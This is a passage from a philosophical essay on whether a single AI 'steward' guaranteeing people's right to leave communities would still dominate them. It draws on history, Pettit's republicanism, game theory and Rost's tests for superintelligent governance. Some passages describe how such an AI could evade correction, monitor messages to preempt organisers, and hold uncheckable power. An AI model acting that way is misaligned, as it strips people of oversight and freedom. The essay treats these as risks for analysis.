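The French courts had opposed the Edict of Nantes from the start, and they registered its revocation. American judges were more independent, and when they struck down a state's barrier to movement, they could usually expect support from the federal government, which had its own reasons to want people, goods and soldiers to move freely. Elected politicians had little to gain by attacking the right to move between states, since millions of voters used it and could imagine needing it again.

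Huguenots were perhaps one in twenty of the French population, and their guarantee was a special privilege that most of their neighbours resented. Enslaved people and Japanese Americans were in a similar position, because their movement mattered little to most voters and the government could restrict it without restricting anyone else's. So elections did not reliably protect the right to move, and in 1850 they helped to destroy it, because the people who wanted the Fugitive Slave Act could vote and the people it threatened mostly could not. State power was not a reliable protection either, since Wisconsin used it to shelter fugitives while South Carolina used it to hold people in slavery.

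A steward's guarantee would probably be safer, then, if everybody relied on the same right than if one unpopular community had a special exemption. A shared right would help most if the steward needed the majority's support, because an AI that did not need it could withdraw everyone's right as easily as one group's.

Two cases cannot establish much about stewards in general. Both are famous partly because the guarantees failed so badly, and a fair sample would include lesser-known guarantees that nobody broke. Too many things also changed at once. Louis XIV had lost his armed opponents at home and made peace abroad before he revoked the edict, so nobody can tell from France alone which mattered more. Próspera adds a third broken guarantee, but it concerned investors and a zone's laws more than freedom to leave.

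An AI steward would not need people to pick cotton or have a dynasty's religion to defend, so it would lack these governments' motives for stopping people from leaving. But it might also not need human helpers, while both governments depended on people who could refuse. Innkeepers hid Huguenots on the way to the border, and northern juries sometimes declined to convict people who had rescued fugitives. A steward that guarded the exits with its own machines would not depend on human guards, who might let people through out of sympathy.

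Neither government ruled the whole world, so people could escape abroad, and some reached Geneva or Ontario. Historians can count those people, but they have no case of a government turning on a minority when no foreign country existed.

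## What the right to move can and cannot do about the authority itself

The four questions from the beginning have different answers in each proposal and each historical case:

| Case | Who holds final power | What it guarantees | What nobody can leave | What would stop it withdrawing the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | The central authority | Leaving a community, but not entering another | The authority and its rules | The usual checks and balances, which Nozick leaves to others |
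| Kukathas's archipelago | Nobody | No community may keep people, but nobody has to free them | Nothing | There is no guarantor |
| Yarvin's Patchwork | Each realm's shareholders | Leaving, with one's property, for any realm that agrees | Nothing, except for wards | Loss of residents, visitors and reputation |
| Próspera | Honduras | Fifty years of stable law for investors | Nothing | An international claim for damages, which did not stop it |
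| Alexander's Archipelago | UniGov | A free ticket and a capital that admits everyone | UniGov, short of leaving the islands | Its citizens' patriotism, or the wizard |
| Tegmark's dictatorship | The AI | Moving between sectors, at least initially | The AI and its universal rules | Only the AI's own aims |
| Bostrom's singleton | The top agency | Whatever it chooses | The singleton | Only its own aims or constitution |
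| France, 1598–1685 | The king | Private belief, and worship in certain places | Nothing, until the king closed the border | Huguenot fortresses, then probably foreign wars |
| United States | The federal government | Entering, leaving and settling in any state | Federal law, short of going abroad | Judges, and voters who use the right |

Patchwork is the only entry whose last column lists the fear of losing residents. No authority stands over Yarvin's realms, so each realm both guarantees the right to leave and loses money when people use it. Nozick, Alexander and Tegmark each describe a system in which one body guarantees the right and other bodies lose the members. In France and the United States, people with some power of their own protected the guarantee for a time, but it failed groups that had lost such power or never had it.

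### Who loses when someone moves

In his essay for the Cato Institute, Somin points out that a single ballot almost never decides an election, while someone who moves does decide which policies to live under. The right to move therefore gives the woman from the farming community much more control over those policies than a vote would, and good reason to learn about them first. But her move puts pressure only on the elders, who lose her work, her taxes and her company, and not on the steward, which loses nothing because it governs both the farm and the city.

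The steward may even gain when a resident moves. Suppose she produces 100 units on the farm, which taxes her at 10 percent, and would produce 120 in the city, which taxes her at 20 percent. The steward takes 5 percent everywhere. If she moves, the farm loses 10 units of revenue, the city gains 24, and the steward's revenue rises from 5 to 6. A steward that depended on this revenue would want to let people move, but that interest might not protect her from the steward itself. If it raised its own rate to 15 percent, it would collect 18 units from her in the city, and she could not avoid the increase by moving again.

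People can also move in order to resist together. The Huguenots could hold out in La Rochelle because so many of them lived behind its walls, and Black migrants to northern cities gained the vote. In both cases, the pressure on the central authority came from what people could do where they lived, rather than from their having left somewhere else. A steward that had overwhelming force and held no elections would have little to fear from either kind of pressure.

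Even the pressure on the elders might disappear. According to Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, human labour will become worthless soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work. The farm would then lose no output when the woman left, and the city would have no economic reason to want her. Communities might still compete for friends or fellow believers. A steward could revive the economic competition by paying each community 10 units a year per resident, so that the farm would lose that money when she left. But the communities would then depend on the steward for their income and have more reason to please it.

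### Nobody bids against a single steward

In Nozick's model, communities bid up a newcomer's share until she gets nearly all the value she adds. The same reasoning applies to the terms on which a steward protects people. Suppose protection costs 2 units a head, and people would pay up to 10 rather than go without it. If several stewards compete, one that charges 9 loses communities to one that charges 6, and the price falls towards 2. A single steward can charge almost 10 because communities have no other steward to turn to.

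Competing stewards could also attract people by treating them better, for example by offering an independent court, watching people less, or letting outsiders inspect their machines. A single steward may do all this out of kindness, but no competitor forces it to.

Nozick's thought experiment has no steward, so his argument that competition improves the terms people get does not support the central authority he adds when he turns to real life.

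A country can stay out of an international tax agreement it thinks is a bad idea, but a community under a single steward could not refuse a tax the steward imposed. About 140 governments have endorsed a plan from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for a minimum tax of 15 percent on multinational firms. Somin expected many of them, including the United States, never to pass the necessary laws, whereas a world government could impose that tax or a much heavier one. Dozens of countries have since passed them, so sovereign states can agree to compete less. The tax may well be a good idea, since competition between countries lets some very profitable firms pay little.

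Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, defend markets and democracy as institutions for the far future and worry less about monopoly. They argue that an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes, and that democracies can break up a firm with too much market power, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Neither check restrains a steward, because it can forbid substitutes, as Tegmark's AI does when it bans rival superintelligences, and no government stands above it to break it up.

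### The layer nobody can leave

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies the same problem in what it calls liberal pluralist futures. In these futures, different groups live by their own values, and the right to leave prevents any group from imposing its values on others. For that right to hold against every group, an enforcer must be able to override them all, and nobody can leave the enforcer. The survey concludes that this "probably isn't fatal", because classical liberalism handles the problem through the state.

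But it also considers the problem more serious after AGI, when the enforcer might have to restrain groups of vastly different ability. If one community runs a superintelligence that could hold its members captive, the steward must be stronger than that superintelligence. The steward is then far stronger than it needs to be to let people leave the farming community, and the farmers are subject to all of that power.

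A defender of the steward can rightly reply that any system of enforced rules must have a final authority. Someone who loses in her country's highest court has no further court at home to appeal to, and few people think this makes all government objectionable. But that court's rulings are final only within that country. A Huguenot whom every French court had failed could still go to Geneva. Under a world steward, the courts in both places would answer to the same authority.

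Another reply is that the last layer can require very little of people. Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilisation spread across many planets and governed at many federated levels, with each wider level demanding less than the one below it. The widest level might require only that planets deal with each other peacefully. People would then have less to escape from, as long as the widest level kept to its limits.

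An authority that demands little can still be powerful, however. If the widest level is only a treaty among planets, it has no force of its own and might be unable to free people from a planet that locked them in, as in Kukathas's archipelago. If it is strong enough to free people from any planet, it is also strong enough to demand more.

### The world of states has no outside either

The best reply may be that people already cannot leave the system of states. States claim nearly all the habitable land on earth, so someone whom none of them will admit has nowhere to go. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria, and nearly all of them declined to take in more. Having many states to apply to did little for a family that none of them would admit. A steward that guaranteed that family a place in some community would have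 given it much more.

That is a strong argument against treating today's world as one of free exit. But closing every border today would take separate decisions by many states, while a single steward could do it with one. Suppose a persecuted group has five possible refuges, each with a 10 percent chance of shutting it out during a given decade. If the five decide independently, the chance that all of them shut it out is 1 in 100,000. A steward with the same 10 percent chance of turning against the group could close every community to it at once, so the group would have a 10 percent chance of being left without a refuge, however many communities there were.

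As at Évian, states share fears and prejudices, and each may refuse refugees because the others have. If 4 of those 10 percentage points come from a panic that affects all five states at once, the chance that they all shut the group out rises to about 4 percent. A steward would then need to be only two and a half times as reliable as an ordinary state to offer the group better odds, compared with ten thousand times if the states were fully independent. Much of the disagreement about a steward therefore depends on how often countries make the same mistake at the same time, and on how much evidence anyone could have about the steward's character.

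### How outsiders shorten a tyranny

These odds concern only whether people have somewhere to go. Rival states may also affect how long a tyranny lasts, as Bryan Caplan argues in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He observes that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because new leaders, who knew that people in freer countries lived better, were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

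If he is right, the misery of their subjects did not end these regimes. A right to move from one starving province to another probably would not have ended them either, since it would not have shown the leaders a better way to govern.

A world tyranny would face no such comparison. Governments with competitors must adopt some new ideas to keep up, and they may misjudge which ones will weaken their hold on power. Caplan points out that a world tyranny, having no competitors, could follow the simpler rule of avoiding all change.

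Caplan puts the overall chance of a lasting world tyranny at 5 percent. He lowers that to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25 percent if that number falls to one. He says these are guesses, but the last two differ by a factor of 250. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. If the chance of a single world government were 50 percent, Caplan's 25 percent would imply a 12.5 percent risk from that possibility alone, more than twice his overall estimate.

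There is little historical evidence behind these guesses. Caplan counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point, because its regimes fell together. He considers a single totalitarian world state the worst case, but warns that totalitarianism would also be more stable than it was in the twentieth century if a few such states divided the world. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states divide the earth, and none makes the others look bad because all three are miserable. Caplan thinks a larger number of states helps mainly by making it more likely that one of them becomes free.

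The argument would apply less well to an AI steward than to a human regime. The AI might have no successors, and seeing a happier society might not change its aims. Rivals could still restrain it by force or by taking in its subjects. If people could retrain or replace the AI, they would be in the position of the Soviet leaders, and a good example abroad might still change their minds.

Rival powers may also not last. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system does, because a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might otherwise use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that a country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. Many people who study AI now take the possibility more seriously.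 In November 2026, for example, Stefan Torges of the research group Forethought warned in *Paths to extreme power concentration* that control of sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive advantage.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* ends with a preference for keeping power distributed, but accepts that this may be impossible if new weapons make attack much easier than defence. One power would then probably end up in charge whatever anyone preferred, and the practical choice would be between better and worse stewards. Comparing a single steward with a world of rivals would give people a reason for regret, but would not help them make that choice.

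### Many ways of life under one holder of power

The different communities that a steward's defenders can point to show diversity among its subjects. This is separate from diversity among powerholders, the people or AIs whose values decide how the world's resources are used. A thousand communities under one AI could differ in religion, property and family life while a single set of values decided what they were all allowed to keep. A parliament whose members disagreed about almost everything might still impose one school system and one marriage law on the whole world.

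Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate that the best number of powerholders is about 10,000 to 1,000,000. In one model, a few people want to fill distant space with as much flourishing as possible, a few others have equally ambitious aims that conflict with this, and most people care mainly about what happens nearby. When space is auctioned, those who care about the distant parts can buy them cheaply. The value of the future is the share that goes to the first group.

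If the first and second groups each contain one person in 10,000, a small set of powerholders will probably include no one from either. The first group's expected share is about 1 percent with 100 powerholders, 9 percent with 1,000 and 43 percent with 10,000. It never exceeds 50 percent, because the second group is as common as the first.

Another model concerns projects that everyone values a little. If each powerholder values such a project a thousandth as much as a private one, at least 1,000 of them must each contribute a share for the deal to be worthwhile for all. Powerholders may also think better if equals argue with them, though most of that benefit comes from the first ten to a hundred. But a larger group is more likely to include someone who would destroy everything. If one person could do that, the first model implies a limit of about 10,000 powerholders.

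The range of 10,000 to 1,000,000 depends on several assumptions:

- Powerholders differ from each other as much as two people picked at random from everyone alive. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so a hundred officials from one government would add less than the models suggest.
- The correct morality values resources in proportion to their amount, so that twice as many galaxies put to good use are twice as good.
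- Powerholders can make deals with each other and keep them.
- Only the chance of a nearly ideal future counts. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups to put bad people in charge.

Forethought says the figures are very sensitive to guesses about how common each kind of person is, and expects the best number of powerholders to be higher once the omitted considerations are included. The range is too uncertain to use as a target for the size of a government. The case against having only one or a few powerholders is stronger, since nearly all the models give a higher number.

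An AI steward that followed its own aims would be a single powerholder, however many communities it looked after. One that reliably carried out the decisions of eight billion voters would share power much more widely, though a lasting majority could still ignore everyone else. People without power could also argue for unusual values, but Forethought notes that they might lack the AI labour to develop their ideas, or might avoid pressing them on powerholders whose goodwill they needed. The discontented residents of Tegmark's sectors keep quiet for a similar reason.

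A steward could do better by giving every community its own share of resources to use or trade as it liked. The communities would then be powerholders in the sense the models require, and the steward could stop any of them from destroying the rest. This may be the most attractive version of the idea. It would work as long as the steward left the shares alone. If the steward took them back, there would be one powerholder again, and the woman could not change that by moving to another community.

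## Whether a power to revoke matters if it is never used

Suppose the steward could revoke the guarantee of exit at any time but never does. Whether this unused power makes people less free depends on what freedom is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### The slave of a kindly master

Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who did most to revive republican political theory, takes his idea of freedom from ancient Rome. In an interview with Persuasion, he described a slave whose master is gentle and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does as he pleases nearly all the time, but the Romans still thought him unfree because he had a master.

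In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes with your choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one, misleads you about it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. It dominates you if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. Pettit objects chiefly to domination over the "basic liberties", the choices people need to flourish in their society, and he counts moving house among them. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them reason for fear or deference.

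*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) discusses a test, devised by the American philosopher Niko Kolodny, that shows what this implies for internal exit. Under the test, someone has power over you if he would succeed in interfering with you, supposing he wanted to and everyone else's will stayed the same.

1. Imagine that the elders want to keep the woman on the farm. The steward still wants her to be free to go, so it opens the gate and the elders fail. They do not dominate her in this choice.
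2. Imagine that the steward wants to keep her on the farm. Nobody is strong enough to stop it, so it succeeds. The steward dominates her.

The steward's kindness does not affect either answer. A revocable right to leave frees her from the elders but makes her dependent on the steward.

Pettit thinks people have more reason to worry about a powerful agent the more likely it is to turn on them, so a kind steward is better than a cruel one. But he thinks they also have a reason to object to living under its power at all, however unlikely it is to turn on them.

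He does concede that having to live under some state is a historical necessity rather than a sign of any particular state's power. An AI steward that prevented rivals from forming could not use that excuse, because its own power would be the reason people had nowhere else to go.

### Freedom as a matter of odds

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think a person's freedom depends on what others actually prevent her from doing. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett 2022) describes their view as measuring freedom by the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents. Since nobody knows for certain what others will prevent, estimates of freedom have to use probabilities. On their view, then, a power that its holder will almost certainly never use takes away almost no freedom.

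In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Kramer describes a gentle giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone else in his community. He could easily become its tyrant, but he loathes the idea and goes off to live alone. Kramer thinks the giant's existence doesn't make his neighbours any less free. An AI steward has comparable power, but unlike the giant, it enforces the common rules and people have to deal with it.

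Carter and Kramer can still explain why the slave of a kindly master is usually unfree, because they count combinations of actions as well as single ones. The slave may be able to walk to town and able to insult his master, but if the insult would get him locked up, he cannot do both. Similarly, the woman might be free to move to the trading city and free to publish an attack on the steward. If she would lose the right to move by publishing, she is less free, even if she never publishes anything. On this view, a steward that would readily revoke the right over what she said takes away a good deal of freedom, and one that would let her go whatever she said takes away very little.

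Pettit objects that if freedom depended on how likely interference was, a slave could make himself freer by charming his master. He denies that anyone becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Carter and Kramer can reply that a slave who has to keep charming his master has lost every combination of actions that includes being rude to him. This is a good reply when the master needs charming, but it gives them no grounds for complaint about a master who would be kind however the slave behaved. Pettit thinks there should be grounds for complaint in that case too.

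### One chance in a thousand or in a million

Suppose one steward has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of closing the gates for good, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The first has a 90.5 percent chance of keeping them open for a century (0.999¹⁰⁰).

| Yearly chance of closing the gates | Chance of closing them within a century | Average time closed during the century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 percent | 4.9 years |
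| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 percent | About 2 days |
| None, because the steward lacks the power | 0 | 0 |

Carter and Kramer would see a large difference between the first two stewards and hardly any between the second and third. Pettit would agree that the second is much safer than the first, but would say that both dominate their subjects and the third does not.

The theories can also recommend different choices. Suppose engineers could build a lock that removed the steward's power to close the gates, but had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of jamming and trapping everyone. The lock would be a hundred times as dangerous as the one-in-a-million steward, with about a 1 percent chance of jamming over a century. Carter and Kramer would prefer the steward. A republican has a reason to prefer the lock, because a jammed lock is an accident and puts nobody at another's mercy. A mother choosing for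 her children should probably take the steward, if she really knew the odds. Non-domination may be valuable, but it is hard to believe it is worth any increase in the risk of being trapped.

People could not learn how likely a steward is to close the gates just by watching it. To be 95 percent confident, from its record alone, that the yearly chance was below 1 in 1,000, they would have to see the gates stay open for about 3,000 years. For 1 in 1,000,000, it would take about three million years. A century of open gates rules out only yearly chances above about 3 percent at the same confidence, and a steward that planned to close them in year 101 would have the same record until then as one that never would. Anyone who says the yearly chance is one in a million must therefore be relying on knowledge of how the steward works.

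Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, offers a republican account that gives probability a larger role. She writes about members of minorities who fear rogue police officers and harassers. She treats people as unfree when they run a risk of arbitrary interference, and argues that in some circumstances the relevant risk is the one they have good reason to believe they face. If that idea extends to stewards, subjects who cannot check the steward's aims might be unfree even if the true chance of arbitrary interference were one in a million.

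### Could anyone meet the republican standard?

Some critics think Pettit's standard is so strict that nobody could be free. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together. In one version, the first master is eager to attack and the other two are kind. The slave plainly depends on those two, since either could ruin him by joining in. In another version, all three are kind. Two masters would now have to turn against him to ruin him, but nothing except their own wills prevents this, and he would still be wise to stay on good terms with all three.

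Everybody is in a similar position, because the people around them could join together against them. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of a group that the caste system treats as untouchable, who draws water from a village well. His neighbours have all come to reject caste, so he no longer thinks about being attacked. They could still attack him together if they changed their minds, and republicans say that other people's good intentions are not enough to make anyone free.

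Simpson then argues that Pettit cannot dismiss such groups as imaginary, because Pettit relies on the people to restrain the state by being ready to resist it together. If a crowd that has not yet organised has the power to restrain a state, it also has the power to crush any one of its members. If it cannot restrain the state, the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible and that people must always rely on one another's virtue. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (2019), Carter and Ronen Shnayderman similarly argue that a related theory, which counts even very improbable constraints, makes unfreedom ubiquitous.

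Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply with the case of a woman who jogs through a park past many houses. Any two residents could overpower her, but they would both have to want to, know this about each other, and have a plan, such as where to meet. Sounding out a neighbour is risky in a decent society, so most would-be attackers never find a partner. Until they do, Lovett and Pettit say, they have only the potential to acquire power over her. In contrast, when a Black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, all the white customers know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will help, so they dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee.

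In his 2026 paper, Pettit extends the reply to the people as a whole. Drivers avoid collisions together by keeping to the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. He thinks citizens can likewise have shared plans for voting out a government or protesting against it without having one for persecuting a neighbour.

The distinction is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how hard it is to organise. Lovett and Pettit admit that Simpson's three masters might find organising very easy, and that the slave would then have good reason to fear them. They say he would fear the probability that the masters will acquire power over him, which brings their view somewhat closer to Carter and Kramer's.

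These arguments do little to defend a single steward. If Simpson is right, everyone already lives at the mercy of others, so republicans cannot single out the steward. But an AI steward can interfere without coordinating with anyone. If Lovett and Pettit are right, that makes it a clear case of domination, because it lacks only the wish to interfere.

Kolodny, by contrast, thinks the real complaint is about inferiority, meaning that one person ranks below another. He thinks unequal power is less objectionable when people can readily escape it, so internal exit would weaken the woman's complaint against the elders. But only human beings can rank above one another in his sense, so an AI steward could not make her its inferior, although any people who controlled it could. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but he considers this the less serious wrong.

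### Control by people who know less than the steward

Governments can also stop people from leaving, but Pettit does not conclude that every government dominates its citizens. He says a government's power is not arbitrary if the people control it, including what he calls corralling power, the power to fence people in. They could control that power by upholding a constitutional ban on corralling, which independent courts would apply and the people would defend through elections, protests and lawsuits. Their control must be good enough that someone who loses a public decision, such as where to build a prison, can attribute the loss to bad luck rather than officials' hostility.

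Control of this kind has to last even if the government changes its mind. A steward that held a referendum on every closure and obeyed the result because it wanted to would be like a master who asks his slave for orders each morning. The slave might run the household for forty years, but the arrangement would end as soon as the master tired of it.

People's last resort against a human government is resistance. Lovett and Pettit say resistance works when people know that others will back them if they protest and have some idea of what to do. An AI steward that read every message could find the organisers before they found one another, and it might persuade each of them separately that nobody else cared. Even if they organised, they would still have to defeat the steward.

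The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow makes this the centre of his case against superintelligent AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if computers took control and we were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He accepts that an AI might ask people what they want and do as they say. But he thinks people under another's power are free only if they can check that power when its holder fails to convince them, and writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could check a superintelligent AI. He concludes that if such an AI is a real prospect, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

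Sparrow also considers an AI that is certain never to turn against humanity. He says it would still dominate people if it could harm them but never wanted to. People would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. According to Simpson, Pettit similarly accepts that an inner obstacle can remove a person's power if it disables them, as a phobia does.

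People can usually tell a phobia from a firm good will, such as a dread of heights from a decision to stay off ladders. The difference may be much less clear in an AI whose makers instilled all its motives in the same way. If no argument, bribe or crisis could ever get a steward to revoke the guarantee of exit, it is hard to say what its power to revoke it amounts to.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that an all-powerful and perfectly good God would dominate humanity in just the way Sparrow describes. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion, and he suggests they should want as much freedom as they can have while still letting a good ruler step in when that is right. In his example, a decadent humanity sets out to destroy every alien civilisation, and the better AI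 is the one that can stop it. He adds that parents dominate their children, and that taking away this power would do the children more harm than good.

Luck agrees with Sparrow that a friendly AI would dominate people, but denies that this is always bad. His argument therefore doesn't show that they would be free. It is a serious reply, because a steward might have excellent reasons to close a gate, such as containing a lethal epidemic. The comparison with parents is weaker, as he partly concedes. Children grow up, and until then courts can remove them from abusive parents. Luck also isn't confident that a real AI would be the right kind of ruler.

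### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a more modest arrangement than most of the stewards proposed so far. A superintelligent AI has authority over one defined task, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research:

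| Test | Problem with a superintelligent authority | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens assess its reasons? | Its reasoning may be beyond human understanding | New theory |
| Accountability: can anyone make it answer for its actions? | Overseers cannot judge its work for themselves | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | It would have to accept limits it could overcome | Technical progress, perhaps |
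| Non-domination: can people contest and restrain it? | The gap in ability gives it uncontrolled power | New theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it keep to its task? | It does so well that people give it more to do | Better institutions |
| Resilience: can the world cope if it fails? | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost calls the failures on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural, because they persist however people build the AI. He uses central banks to explain why so many safeguards fail. Legislators understand less about money than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, another may hold. But they all require overseers who can judge performance for themselves, so they weaken together once an AI surpasses its overseers at everything.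 A constitution, a court and an elected assembly above a steward might therefore provide only one safeguard between them.

When a human institution dominates people, republicans recommend reforming it, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost argues that there is nothing to reform in this way when the domination comes from the difference in ability. He thinks Pettit's theory assumes that people can tell when power over them is arbitrary. He also thinks nobody has worked out what it would mean for people who can't tell to contest a decision.

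Internal exit is easier to check than most of what a steward does. A farmer who cannot evaluate the steward's climate model can still see whether it lets her leave. Rost himself suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results. This would help them notice that the steward had broken its promise, but they would still need some way to make it let people leave again.

Rost anticipates the complaint that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. He answers that the tests give mixed results for human institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and emergency powers doing worse on corrigibility. This is a fair defence of the six tests together, but it is weaker for non-domination, where the result follows almost directly from assuming an AI that nobody can restrain. The useful part of his finding is that careful constitutional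 limits do not change that result.

### Exit as a republican remedy

Republican thinkers usually try to restrain power through votes, courts and protest. In *Exit Left* (2017), the American political theorist Robert Taylor argues that they have neglected exit, the ability to leave. A worker who can easily find another job does not need a kind boss, because a boss who bullies her loses her to a competitor. Taylor makes the same argument about marriage and local governments, and he wants the state both to permit people to leave and to help them afford it.

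This remedy can satisfy a strict republican because it does not depend on the powerful person's will. Suppose the worker could earn the same elsewhere, but changing jobs would cost her $500. Whatever his character, her boss can impose at most about $500 worth of mistreatment before she leaves, and almost none if the state pays the $500. But if one company owns every workplace, paying for her move does not limit its power.

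Internal exit applies Taylor's remedy to communities, where it limits the power of elders, husbands and bosses. It does not limit the steward's power, because the steward loses nobody when people move between communities. Taylor's scheme also needs a government to maintain competition and pay for people to leave, and people have to restrain that government by some means other than exit.

Even a rival steward might not be enough to free the woman from her own steward's power. Suppose two AI stewards divided the world and hers decided to keep her. By Kolodny's test, she would escape its power only if she could cross the border in spite of it, or if the other steward was already willing and able to fetch her. The Berlin Wall held most East Germans in the same way, despite a rival government next door.

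## Whether a steward could make the right to leave irrevocable

If the steward could give up its power to close the gates, it would no longer dominate the woman in her choice to leave. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that no sovereign could give up such a power. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a sovereign can repeal the laws he makes, so he can free himself from a troublesome law whenever he pleases. Promising himself to keep the law would not help. Hobbes wrote that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because he can release himself from the promise.

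On this view, the right to leave would remain revocable even if a steward wrote it into its highest law and called it irrevocable, as Henry IV did with his edict. Adding a court above the steward would not help because, as Yarvin argued, the court would become the new sovereign.

Hobbes was writing about what a sovereign may lawfully do, but rulers also have to consider what they would lose by breaking a promise. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe because the promiser cannot break it or has no incentive to. An AI steward might make a credible commitment to let people leave if someone else could punish it for stopping them, or if its makers built it so that it would never stop them.

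### A king whom Parliament could remove

The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast gave the standard example of punishment by others in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings of England did not always repay their loans. Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt in 1672, and his lenders could not force him to pay in full. After William of Orange invaded in 1688 and James II fled, Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary on terms that left Parliament in control of taxation. A law of 1701 also ended the crown's power to dismiss judges at will.

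After that, people lent far more. The government owed about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million in 1697. It paid 14 percent interest on a long-term loan in 1693 but only about 3 percent in the 1730s.

William could borrow because Parliament had removed two kings in forty years and might remove a third. More generally, the threat of being deposed or replaced constrains a ruler (Desierto and Koyama 2026). Hobbes, who had lived through the English Civil War, expected such arrangements to fail because "powers divided mutually destroy each other". Supporters of the exiled Stuarts did rebel several times, but England did not have another civil war on the scale of the 1640s.

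The institutions may not have been enough alone. The political scientist David Stasavage later found that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, the party with closer ties to its creditors, were in power. Parliament also had help from abroad in 1688, when William brought a Dutch army, whereas people living under a world steward would have no outside power to ask for help.

### Why subjects have to resist together

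Subjects without a foreign ally have to restrain the ruler themselves. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. In his model, a ruler decides whether to violate the rights of two groups, and each group then decides whether to challenge him without knowing what the other will do. He falls only if both challenge him.

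Some invented payoffs show the difficulty. Suppose farmers and traders each enjoy 8 units a year while the gates are open. Closing the gates takes 3 units from each group. Resisting costs a group 1 unit and reopens the gates only if both groups resist. Once the steward has closed the gates, the payoffs are as follows, with the farmers' first:

| | Traders submit | Traders resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmers submit** | 5, 5 | 5, 4 |
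| **Farmers resist** | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

Both groups do better if both resist, but a group that resists alone does worse than one that submits. The farmers should resist only if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that the traders will. A steward that controlled the news could therefore keep the gates closed by making each group doubt that the other would resist, even if everyone hated the closure.

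The steward can do better still by closing the gates only to the farmers and giving the traders 1 of the 3 units it takes. The traders then have 9 units if they submit and 7 if they help the farmers, so they have no immediate reason to help. Under Louis XIV, the Huguenots' neighbours were in much the same position.

The traders may still help if they think ahead. Suppose they value a unit next year as much as *d* units now. Suppose also that abandoning the farmers leaves the traders without allies, and that the steward then closes their gates too. Abandoning the farmers then gains the traders 2 units this year but loses them 3 in every later year. Helping is the better choice if *d* is above 0.4, so traders who see the danger and are moderately patient would help.

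Weingast concludes that limits on a government last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them. A constitution can help by settling beforehand which acts both groups will treat as violations. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends this concern with coordination to legal order in general. People willing to punish a wrong still need a shared way to recognize one. A breach of a rule such as "no closed gates" is much easier for them to recognize than a breach of a rule against excessive interference.

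The rule should also protect everyone equally. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, argues that the rule of law tends to last longer when the law is more equal. If the steward can lawfully bar only farmers from leaving, traders may not see the ban as a threat to themselves.

### What Myerson's captains could do

Resistance restrains a ruler only if he needs the people who resist. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studies the people a ruler needs most, the captains who fight for him. In the model, a leader who wins an island collects its revenue until a challenger arrives and he must fight again. He promises his captains a share of the revenue, but once he has won he is tempted to keep their share.

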